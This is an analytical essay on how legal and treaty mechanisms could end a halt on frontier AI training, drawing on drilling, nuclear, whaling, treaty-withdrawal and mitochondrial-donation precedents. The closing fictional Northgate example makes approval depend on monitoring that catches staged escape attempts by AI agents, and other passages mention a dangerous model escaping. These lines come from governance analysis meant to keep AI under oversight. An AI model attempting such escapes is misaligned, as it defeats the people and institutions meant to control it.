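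The judge ended the halt on deepwater drilling after 25 days because the government had explained it badly, not because he had found drilling safe. Before granting a temporary order against the halt, he also had to compare the harms of keeping it and lifting it. He counted lost contracts, jobs and domestic energy, but hardly considered what could happen if the halt was lifted by mistake, and did not estimate the harm from a second blowout.

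On July 8 an appeals court refused to reinstate the drilling moratorium because the government had not shown that irreparable harm was likely before the appeal was heard, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). The judges noted that nothing suggested drilling would resume before then. An AI developer could restart within hours, so a court might well rule differently on an AI halt.

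Four days later Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another, which was to last until November 30 at the latest. He gave fuller reasons for it and defined the banned drilling by equipment instead of depth. The Fifth Circuit appeals court then saw no point in ruling on the first moratorium, so no higher court settled whether it was lawful. Salazar lifted the second on October 12.

Although the Interior Department lost the main case over its drilling moratorium, it still largely decided when drilling resumed. Judge Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for its "defiance", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 because his original order had forbidden only the first moratorium. Feldman also ordered officials to decide several drilling applications within 30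 days, but the appeals court suspended that deadline. On February 28, 2011, more than four months after lifting the moratorium, the department approved the first new deepwater well of the kind it had banned.

### Training as speech

Villasenor thinks there is a "good (though untested) argument" that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives companies a right to train models on lawfully obtained data. The argument starts from the right to receive information. The opposing argument is that training is an industrial process, and that a limit on computing power does not restrict any opinion or subject.

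If the argument succeeded, it could change the default rule as well as how strong the government's reasons had to be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film censor either to license a film promptly or to go to court and prove that it could ban it. On that model, a halt could not continue just because the regulator was undecided. But the Court said in 2002 that these safeguards don't apply to permit rules that ignore the content of speech, as a compute threshold does. In 2025 it upheld the TikTok law on national security grounds, even while assuming that the law affected speech. A well-supported halt would probably survive, though a court might suspend it while the case went on.

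### Residents against reactors

People Against Nuclear Energy, a group from around Three Mile Island, tried to stop the restart of Unit 1 by arguing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider how it would damage residents' mental health. An appeals court agreed in 1982, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The justices accepted that fear can make people ill, but they read the National Environmental Policy Act as covering only the effects of physical changes to the environment, and held that the risk of an accident was not such a change.

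A law on AI could require the regulator to take public distress into account. Opponents of a restart would then have an argument to make in court, but the regulator would have a reason to keep a halt in place whenever somebody frightened enough people.

In Japan, residents can sue a utility on the grounds that its reactor threatens their lives and health, without showing that the regulator broke the law. In March 2016 the Otsu District Court ordered Kansai Electric to stop two reactors at Takahama that the Nuclear Regulation Authority had approved, one of which was running. The judges thought the company had not adequately explained its safety measures. The Osaka High Court reversed the order a year later, after accepting that the regulator's standards were reasonable and that the company met them.

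In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred the third reactor at the Ikata nuclear plant from operating until the following September because of the risk from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away that had a gigantic eruption roughly 90,000 years ago. Another panel of the same court reversed the order in September 2018, reasoning that there were no good grounds to expect such an eruption and that society tolerates risks this remote. The court blocked the reactor again in January 2020 and allowed it again in March 2021. The volcano had hardly changed over those years, but the judges disagreed about how small a risk has to be before people may ignore it and who bears the burden of proof.

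### Europe

A developer that the European Commission ordered off the market could ask the EU's General Court to annul the order, normally within two months. Other people can usually sue only if the decision concerns them "directly and individually". Ten families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, and a Sami youth association, failed this test when they challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that climate change did not single them out, because it affects everyone. On that reasoning, a danger to all of humanity would not give any individual a right to sue.

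EU member governments can challenge a Commission decision in court without showing that it directly affects them. Sweden sued over the Commission's approval of paraquat, a very toxic weedkiller, and in 2007 the court annulled the approval. A government could challenge the lifting of an EU restriction on an AI model in the same way.

A European judge asks whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary and does not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. A halted developer would argue that closely monitoring training runs would protect the public well enough. The regulator could respond by citing the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act on a serious risk before the science is certain.

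*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) tested both ideas. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost. The court said that a ban cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but authorities don't have to wait until the danger is proven. They may also depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Under the same rules, the Commission could keep an AI restriction in place after a panel had found a model safe, but it would have to answer the panel's arguments in detail.

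Delay can break trade law even if nobody orders a halt. In June 1999 several EU governments declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops, and for years no application got final approval. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had run an undeclared moratorium and caused "undue delay" in handling 24 of 27 products. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

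The agreement in that case covers food, animals and plants, so a complaint about AI would need another basis. A WTO panel can only tell a government to comply, not cancel its measure, though the winning government may eventually be allowed to retaliate with tariffs. Since 2019 the WTO has had too few appeal judges to hear a case, so a government that loses can block the result by appealing.

### Asking a judge to impose the halt

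On November 12, 2026, without first going to a regulator, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under a California law against unfair competition and say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in the abortion pill case, but state courts set their own rules on who can sue, and California's highest court accepted this kind of injury under the same law in 2023.

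Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a Highlands County court on September 28 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). OpenAI resumed training three days later, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states have sued for financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

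A judge who granted the states' request would also decide when the halt ends. OpenAI would eventually return with evidence that its models were aligned, and the judge would have to rule on whether they were, even though researchers don't agree on how to test for alignment. Judges can appoint experts to help, as the licensing board did with its special master at Three Mile Island, but state courts could still reach different conclusions about the same model.

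Companies that pause together may also be sued. In September four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down. Their evidence was mostly that the heads of the other three companies had publicly welcomed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay on the day he published it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Proving an agreement from that will be hard. If the companies signed one, safety concerns might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and said such concerns were for Congress to address.

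### Whether judges can weigh such evidence

In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, two American judges disagreed about how courts should review an agency's scientific decisions. David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence, and wanted courts to concentrate on procedure. Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. In 1983 the Supreme Court moved closer to Bazelon when it said courts should be most deferential to an agency making predictions "at the frontiers of science".

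Hornbeck partly supports Leventhal's view that judges can review technical decisions. Feldman didn't need engineering training to notice that the report discussed drilling at 1,000 feet while the ban began at 500. A judge could also ask why an agency lifted a halt on runs below 10^26 operations when it had tested only models trained with a tenth as many. But Feldman also dismissed technical studies of blowout equipment because he couldn't understand how they supported the moratorium, which may have been due as much to the government's explanation as to the studies. In the Ikata nuclear plant cases, the judges had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable, and their answers kept changing.

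Courts are better at catching an agency's careless or dishonest explanation than at deciding whether training is safe. That helps the agency's critics only if they can see the explanation.

### Secret evidence

The June export controls on Anthropic's models would have been hard to challenge. Congress exempted export control decisions from the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test in 2018, so the company would have had to argue that the order broke the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers. Anyone who objected when the controls ended would have had even less basis for a challenge, because neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

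Judges sometimes rule against the government even when it cites national security. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company filed two suits. A federal judge paused the label in one suit, but an appeals court refused to pause it in the other, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

American judges can read classified evidence in private, but then only the government's lawyers can explain it to them. In the Iranian group's case, the court ruled in 2010 that the State Department should at least have shown the group the unclassified evidence and let it respond before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2013, in the case of a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. It held that if an authority keeps evidence from the court, the judges must decide on what remains, and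 cancel the measure if that evidence doesn't justify it.

That rule protects a halted developer well, but it could also end a justified halt because an intelligence agency would not reveal a source. Britain lets security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, challenge secret evidence for someone who cannot see it, though they generally can't discuss the evidence with that person. Such an advocate would be more useful to citizens challenging a restart than to a developer, which already knows most of the evidence about its own systems. Those citizens might otherwise see only a redacted decision and the developer's public statements.

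## When the parties to a treaty disagree

When governments disagree about ending an international halt, the outcome usually depends on the treaty's voting rule. A national court can settle a dispute about a halt within its own country because everyone there has to accept its ruling, but governments have no such court unless they create one.

### Who effectively decides

Suppose five governments halt training together, and the highest risks of disaster they would accept when training resumes are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.1 percent. They agree that, on the evidence, the risk is 16 percent when the halt begins and halves every year.

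| Rule for ending the halt | Government that effectively decides | When the halt ends |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government may end it | The least cautious, which accepts 10 percent | After 1 year |
| Three of the five must agree | The middle one, which accepts 2 percent | After 3 years |
| All five must agree | The most cautious, which accepts 0.1 percent | After 8 years |

The effect of requiring consensus in a treaty therefore depends on the default rule. The most cautious government decides if the halt continues until all five parties agree to lift it, and the least cautious decides if the halt lapses unless all five agree to extend it. The US–China council that Scher and colleagues propose is of the first type, and Finke's five-year agreement is apparently of the second.

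### Five chances to be wrong

Governments can also misread the evidence. Suppose each of the five has a 10 percent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, independently of the others. If resuming is unsafe and any one government can end the halt, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Under majority rule, at least three must be wrong, which has a 0.9 percent chance. If all five must agree to end the halt, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, but a single mistaken government can then prolong the halt when resuming is safe.

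| Votes needed to lift the halt | Chance of lifting it when resuming is unsafe | Chance of keeping it when resuming is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 8 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

The best voting rule depends on how much more harmful it is to lift the halt by mistake than to keep it by mistake. If resuming is as likely to be unsafe as safe, a simple majority does the least expected harm when mistaken lifting is up to 9 times as harmful as mistaken holding. Four votes out of five is best between 9 and 729 times, and unanimity is best only above 729. Someone who includes human extinction in the harm might well go that high, but someone who merely thinks mistaken lifting is much worse should prefer four votes to five.

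The 41 percent in the first row is an example of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). In their model, every party wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often, because the most optimistic party can act without the rest. The problem gets worse as the group grows. If a project's true value is one standard deviation of the parties' errors below zero, a group of four has about a 50 percent chance that at least one party goes ahead.

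They point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic party can then stop a good project. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the UN.

A government can partly correct for this on its own by asking, before it leaves a halt or blocks the end of one, why the others saw the same evidence and disagreed. In one version of the model, four parties that cannot communicate do best if each acts only when its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

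One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that under their principle Galileo should apparently have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing". But if Galileo had been wrong about the sun, the harm would have been small. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks ordinary negotiation and regulation already control the problem in most fields. He makes exceptions for small chances of enormous harm, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three.

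### When the governments share a mistake

The low figures in the table depend on the governments making mistakes independently. They would not do so if they all relied on the same developer's tests. Suppose that the tests mislead all five governments in one case out of 20, and that each government also makes enough mistakes of its own to keep its total chance of error at 10 percent. Under a majority rule, the chance of lifting the halt by mistake rises from 0.9 percent to about 5 percent. Under unanimity it rises from 0.001 percent to 5 percent, so requiring two extra votes reduces the risk by almost nothing. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 10 percent under every rule.

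A second set of tests by people who hadn't seen the first would reduce that risk more than a sixth vote would. But testing can't correct for governments' interests. If three of the five governments had developers eager to resume, they could outvote the other two even if they understood the evidence.

### The whaling moratorium

Governments have run an international halt on commercial whaling under a demanding voting rule for 40 years. The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 convention, can change its binding rules on whaling only with three quarters of the votes cast. On July 23, 1982, it set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982), so the proposal would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. Eight members still had whaling industries, and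 all of them except Spain voted against the proposal, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

The new rule kept catch limits at zero until the International Whaling Commission changed them. It looked temporary because the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* called for a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which members would consider other catch limits, but the deadline applied only to the assessment. The three-quarters rule, which had protected the whalers before 1982 by letting just over a quarter of the votes block a ban, now let the same share keep the ban in place.

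The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for setting safe catches. It allowed no hunting of any population below 54 percent of its size before whaling began, and its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70 percent of that size. The Commission accepted a draft of the formula in 1992, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Commission put off any vote on ending the ban until it had an inspection scheme.

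In May 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the formula. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired its scientific committee, resigned as chairman but remained a member. He asked what the point of the committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with contempt", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. He noted that adopting the formula would not have ended the ban, because members still had to debate inspections and whether whalers could kill whales humanely.

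The Commission endorsed the formula in 1994 but has never used it. Negotiators then argued for years about inspections, including how many foreign observers each fleet should carry, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. The Japan Times' *IWC stands by whaling ban* (2000) reports that in July 2000 a Japanese delegate accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of delaying the scheme on purpose. He may have been right about the motive, but there was good reason to want inspectors, because Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 whales that they never reported.

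Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that in 2006 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the whaling ban "no longer necessary". The ban stayed in place because ending it required three quarters of the votes. By 2007 the members had recognised that they were at an impasse.

Members of the International Whaling Commission tried hardest to compromise in 2010, when they discussed allowing limited whaling for ten years in return for smaller catches. Japan had offered to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but other members wanted a date for ending the hunt there altogether. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that the talks collapsed after almost three years, and that campaigners against whaling called this a success because the ban on commercial whaling remained. The campaigners had little reason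 to compromise when the ban would continue anyway.

The exit condition failed because the members had voted for the ban for different reasons. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002) attributes the ban both to scientific uncertainty about whale numbers and to disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The formula addressed the first concern, but no formula could satisfy a government that opposed killing whales. Governments could also support an AI halt for different reasons. Some might fear losing control of AI, some might fear unemployment, and some might want time to catch up. Proof that training was safe might persuade only the first group to end the halt.

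### Three ways around the ban

Norway, Iceland and Japan all resumed commercial whaling without winning a vote to end the ban. The convention lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting promptly. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Norway kept its objection, so the ban has never bound it. Iceland did not object in 1982, but it left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection.

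Japan withdrew its objection after negotiations with the United States, which could restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. It stopped commercial whaling in the late 1980s but continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research. In 2018 it asked the Commission to let members hunt whale populations that the scientists considered healthy and to lower the majority needed to change the rules. Members rejected the proposal. Japan left the following year and now hunts only in its own waters.

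The 2026 figures for Norway and Japan, and the number of fin whales killed in Iceland, come from WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

| Country | How it avoided the ban | Commercial whaling resumed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection in 1982 | 1993 | Quota of 1,400 minke whales, though it usually takes far fewer |
| Iceland | Left, then rejoined with an objection | 2006 | 80 fin whales killed by mid-October, after two years without a hunt |
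| Japan | Research permits, then withdrawal | 2019 | Up to 412 whales authorised |

The International Whaling Commission is still deadlocked. At its meeting in Hobart, Australia, which ended in October 2026, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. A draft resolution that could have allowed commercial whaling to resume was dropped on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). Iceland may end its own hunt by law, and its government plans to introduce a bill next spring.

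The ban has still saved many whales. In the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 a year, and the three countries' quotas for 2026 add up to about 2,100. The ban survived three defections because Norway's hunt did not cancel out other countries' restraint. An AI halt would be much more fragile, because a single defection by a leading country would push the others to resume development.

### Leaving instead of agreeing

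The arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed have no test for when their work is done, but they let members leave, usually after giving notice.

| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice required to leave | Members that have given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea |
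| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | None in the survey |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | None in the survey |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | None in the survey |

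The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Either country could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Russia objected, but the treaty gave it no say in whether his reasons were sufficient.

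Members of Congress had no vote on the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two of them sued, arguing that a president could not leave a treaty without Congress's approval, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a separate treaty on nuclear missiles. A country that leaves an AI halt could likewise lose other agreements it wanted to keep.

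North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many governments never accepted this claim, but the treaty named nobody to rule on it. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

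In both cases the country that wanted to leave also judged whether it had good reason to leave. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, the United States or China could in effect end the halt for everyone by leaving, whatever majority the treaty required to lift it. The 41 percent in the first row of the voting table would then be a better guide to the danger than the 0.001 percent in the last, at least if all five parties were able to race.

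Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not fully solve the problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A great power could also stop complying.

Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection". He prefers measures that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. Those would be easier to keep, but they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. He also leaves out inspections, which are meant to keep suspicion alone from ending an agreement.

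### Weighted votes

If each country has one vote, either side can win by recruiting members. Environmental groups say that Japan built an alliance of African and Caribbean states that now represents its interests in the Whaling Commission. An AI treaty could weight votes instead, for example by how many AI chips each country has. But the United States would probably then have more than half the votes and could decide alone.

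Weighted voting can also give one country an effective veto. The most important decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about a sixth, so it can block them by itself.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better method for settling disagreements. Its parties must first try to reach consensus on tighter limits. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and the countries without them to end a halt. Neither group could then lift the halt over the other's objection, but requiring the second majority would also raise the risk of keeping it in place by mistake.

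### Smaller decisions

A vote to raise a compute cap by a small amount risks less than a vote to end a halt, so more governments might agree to it. They could also let any two parties delay the next increase for six months. Bostrom and his co-authors note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when others can undo the action. Small steps are easier to undo, as long as no dangerous model has already escaped.

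Lifting a halt in gradual steps can fail, as the whaling moratorium shows. The scientists' formula treated each whale population separately, so the Commission could have allowed hunting of the most plentiful whales first. Governments that opposed all whaling had no reason to allow even that. Gradual steps help only if the governments that can block them are willing to let the halt end eventually.

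Parties could also agree on a formula and bring it into force in the same treaty. If the Whaling Commission had done that in 1982, its scientists' limits would have applied automatically unless three quarters of the voters stopped them. For AI, this would rely heavily on conditions that experts had written years earlier, and a developer might meet them without being safe. Letting a smaller majority suspend the formula would reduce that danger.

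### Arbitration

A neutral tribunal could rule on narrow questions that a vote cannot settle, such as whether a developer has met a written condition or a country has given valid notice. Governments would be unlikely to let it decide how much risk is acceptable.

In 2010 Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice over its scientific whaling in the Antarctic. The court ruled in 2014 that Japan's research aims did not justify killing so many whales, and ordered it to stop the programme. Japan obeyed, but in 2015 it announced a new Antarctic research programme and stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over similar cases. China does not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, so an AI treaty would have to create its own tribunal or give the court jurisdiction. The treaty would also need deadlines for rulings, because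 one that took almost four years would come long after a country had restarted development.

### Notice periods

Notice of withdrawal gives the other parties time to prepare for a restart. Suppose a country leaves with chips and a data centre ready to use, while its rival has to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, according to Finke, while the fastest plan for a much larger, one-gigawatt centre is twelve months. With four months' notice, the rival could finish the smaller centre just as the first country began training. If it needed the larger one, it would start eight months behind.

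Finke recommends four months' notice for a different reason. If a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips and is starting to build, he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, which a long notice period would prevent. If no such outsider existed, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all.

The two purposes need different notice periods, so a treaty could have both. A member could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and after a year or more if it had changed its mind. The inspectors' finding would determine which period applied, and the departing country might reject it, as North Korea rejected other governments' reading of its notice.

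A notice period also helps only if the restrictions still apply during it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and its navy spent the next two years designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was far larger than the treaty allowed. Japan began building the ship in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty expired. An AI treaty could forbid a departing country from buying more training chips during the notice period and let inspectors stay until the last day, but they would have a harder time noticing a team that was only designing the next training run.

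## Dividing the decision among several bodies

A council of governments could vote on ending a halt and leave other bodies to write the conditions, run the tests and judge the results. A tribunal could review the council's decision afterwards.

The main reason to divide the work is that no single body does all of it well. Scientists can judge the evidence, but nobody elected them to accept a risk for everyone else, and few elected leaders could tell a good test from a bad one. Dividing the work also makes it harder to present a political decision as a scientific one. When England's ministers allowed fracking again in 2022, they could not pretend that the science had changed, because the British Geological Survey, not the ministry, had written the report on the evidence.

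Dividing the decision also has drawbacks. Every handover takes time, and every extra body can block a sound application. It also becomes less clear who is responsible. After a disaster, the testers could say that they only ran the tests, and the ministers could say that they followed the scientists. A reviewer who expects others to catch her mistakes may also take less care.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

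Several British bodies shared the decision to lift a ban on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. According to Newcastle Hospitals, about one child in 5,000 is born with mutations in this DNA that can cause devastating disease, and there is no cure. In the treatment, an embryologist moves the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all the genes, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

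In 2008 Parliament changed the law to let ministers propose regulations allowing mitochondrial donation. Ministers received a request to do so in November 2010 and turned to the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which convened an expert panel. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014 and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. An independent ethics council and two public consultations also examined it. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48 (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015, *Research into Policy*).

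Even after the votes, no clinic could treat a patient until the HFEA found the techniques safe and effective enough, and in 2014 its panel had asked for more experiments. Three research groups had published results by late 2016, and the panel assessed them in the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016). In most of the stem cell lines grown from the altered embryos, very little of the mother's mitochondrial DNA remained. In a few lines it multiplied again, sometimes until it had almost replaced the donor's. The panel could not rule out the same "reversion" in a child, so it recommended the treatment only for women who were unlikely to benefit from the simpler method of testing their embryos.

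The HFEA's board accepted this unanimously on December 15, 2016 (Barton, 2016, *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016*). It also agreed on measurable standards for the embryologists, including that more than 70 percent of their embryos had to survive the procedure. The clinic in Newcastle received the first licence on March 16, 2017 (The Scientist, *U.K. Moves Forward With Three-Parent IVF*), and a separate committee then had to approve each patient.

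| Body | What it decided | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Whether two named techniques should be lawful | Whether a clinic was ready to use them |
| Expert panel | What to recommend, and for which patients | Anything binding |
| HFEA board | Whether clinics could apply for a licence | Whether to allow a third technique that the panel found promising, because the law did not permit it |
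| Licence Committee | Whether the Newcastle clinic could offer the treatment | Which patients it could treat |
| Statutory Approvals Committee | Whether each patient could have it | Whether to approve women outside the limits in the law |

The process took six years and four months, from the request in November 2010 to the licence. Some women probably became too old for treatment while they waited. But dividing the work may not have caused most of the delay, because the research was unfinished for nearly all of that time. After the Newcastle team published its main experiments in June 2016, the panel, the board and the Licence Committee took nine months between them.

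Critics said that Parliament had rushed the law. Craven and colleagues, who belong to the Newcastle team and so had an interest in the answer, reply that the debate had lasted 17 years. Both are partly right, because the debate was long but the reversion results came out after the vote. Parliament could reasonably vote before seeing those results because another body still had to judge the safety evidence.

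The bodies were less separate than they appear in the table. The panel's chair, Andy Greenfield, also sat on the HFEA's board, where he presented the report and joined the vote to accept it. The panel had listed the missing experiments in 2014, so in 2016 it was judging whether its own conditions had been met. Greenfield told the board that limiting the treatment to a narrow group was an ethical decision, not a scientific one. His panel of scientists had therefore estimated the risk and also recommended what level was acceptable.

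By July 1, 2025, the HFEA had approved 35 patients for mitochondrial donation, according to its statement on the births. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) describes the first eight children, who were all healthy at birth and developing normally. Five had no detectable trace of their mother's mutation. The highest level in any baby's blood was 16 percent, and Newcastle Hospitals says these mutations cause disease only above about 80 percent. Three children had medical problems, including an abnormal heart rhythm, which the doctors could not attribute directly to the treatment.

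These results are encouraging, but the oldest child was only five, and the clinic's own team collected the data. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, think recent data still raise questions about how reliably the techniques prevent disease. The committee had also approved every application it had decided when McFarland and colleagues wrote. The clinic may have chosen its patients well, since it had reviewed 196 referrals and sent the committee only 36 applications, or the committee's review may add little to the clinic's own.

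As with the nuclear reactors, no rival gained a lead while the HFEA deliberated. The HFEA could also lift the ban one patient at a time and refuse the next application if a child fell ill. An AI regulator could partly copy this by approving a training run in stages, much as Asselstine wanted for Three Mile Island.

### When another reviewer helps

Suppose a developer's safeguards have a flaw, and each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose all three rely on the same evidence, which has a 5 percent chance of hiding the flaw from all of them. The chance that they all miss it becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent.

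| Reviewers who share the same evidence | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 percent |
| 2 | 6.0 percent |
| 3 | 5.1 percent |
| 10 | 5.0 percent |

When reviewers all read the same file, a second reviewer helps a lot, but the third adds little and the next seven add almost nothing. Two reviewers with separate evidence would do better than ten reading the same file. If each set of evidence had its own 5 percent chance of hiding the flaw, both reviewers would miss it only 2.1 percent of the time.

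Extra reviewers can also make each other careless. If each of three reviewers relaxes because two others will look, and so misses 20 percent of visible flaws, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 5.8 percent, hardly better than with two careful reviewers. More vetoes also mean more mistaken refusals, as with votes on a treaty. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe applications, three reviewers will together reject 27 percent of them.

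The British case shows the value of separate evidence. The three research groups together saw reversion in 5 of the 31 cell lines they had grown from embryos made by mitochondrial donation. The Newcastle group had grown only five lines and saw it in one. If the true rate was 5 in 31, a laboratory with five lines would have had about a 40 percent chance of seeing no reversion. The HFEA's committees could not have discovered the problem by reviewing such a result repeatedly.

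### One request, two procedures

Suppose a treaty between the United States, China and a dozen other countries has halted all training above 10^25 operations. Northgate, a fictional Californian developer, asks to train a model with three times that amount. The treaty allows this only if Northgate's monitoring system catches at least 99 of every 100 staged escape attempts by AI agents. The treaty could leave the whole decision to one international agency or divide it among several bodies.

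| Step | Single agency | Divided roles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The agency wrote them and can change them | The governments adopted them with the treaty, and only they can change them |
| Evidence | Northgate's safety case on March 1; inspectors repeat its tests by March 31 | Northgate's safety case on March 1; two teams from different countries test separately by April 15 |
| Judgement | The agency's staff, by April 20 | Nine scientists, who publish their individual opinions by May 15 |
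| Decision | The agency's director, by April 30 | A council of governments, by June 15; the United States and China must both agree |
| Review | A tribunal, if anyone appeals after the run has started | A tribunal, which rules on any challenge by July 15, before the run starts |
| Earliest start | May 1 | July 16 |
| If someone misses a deadline | The halt continues | The halt continues |
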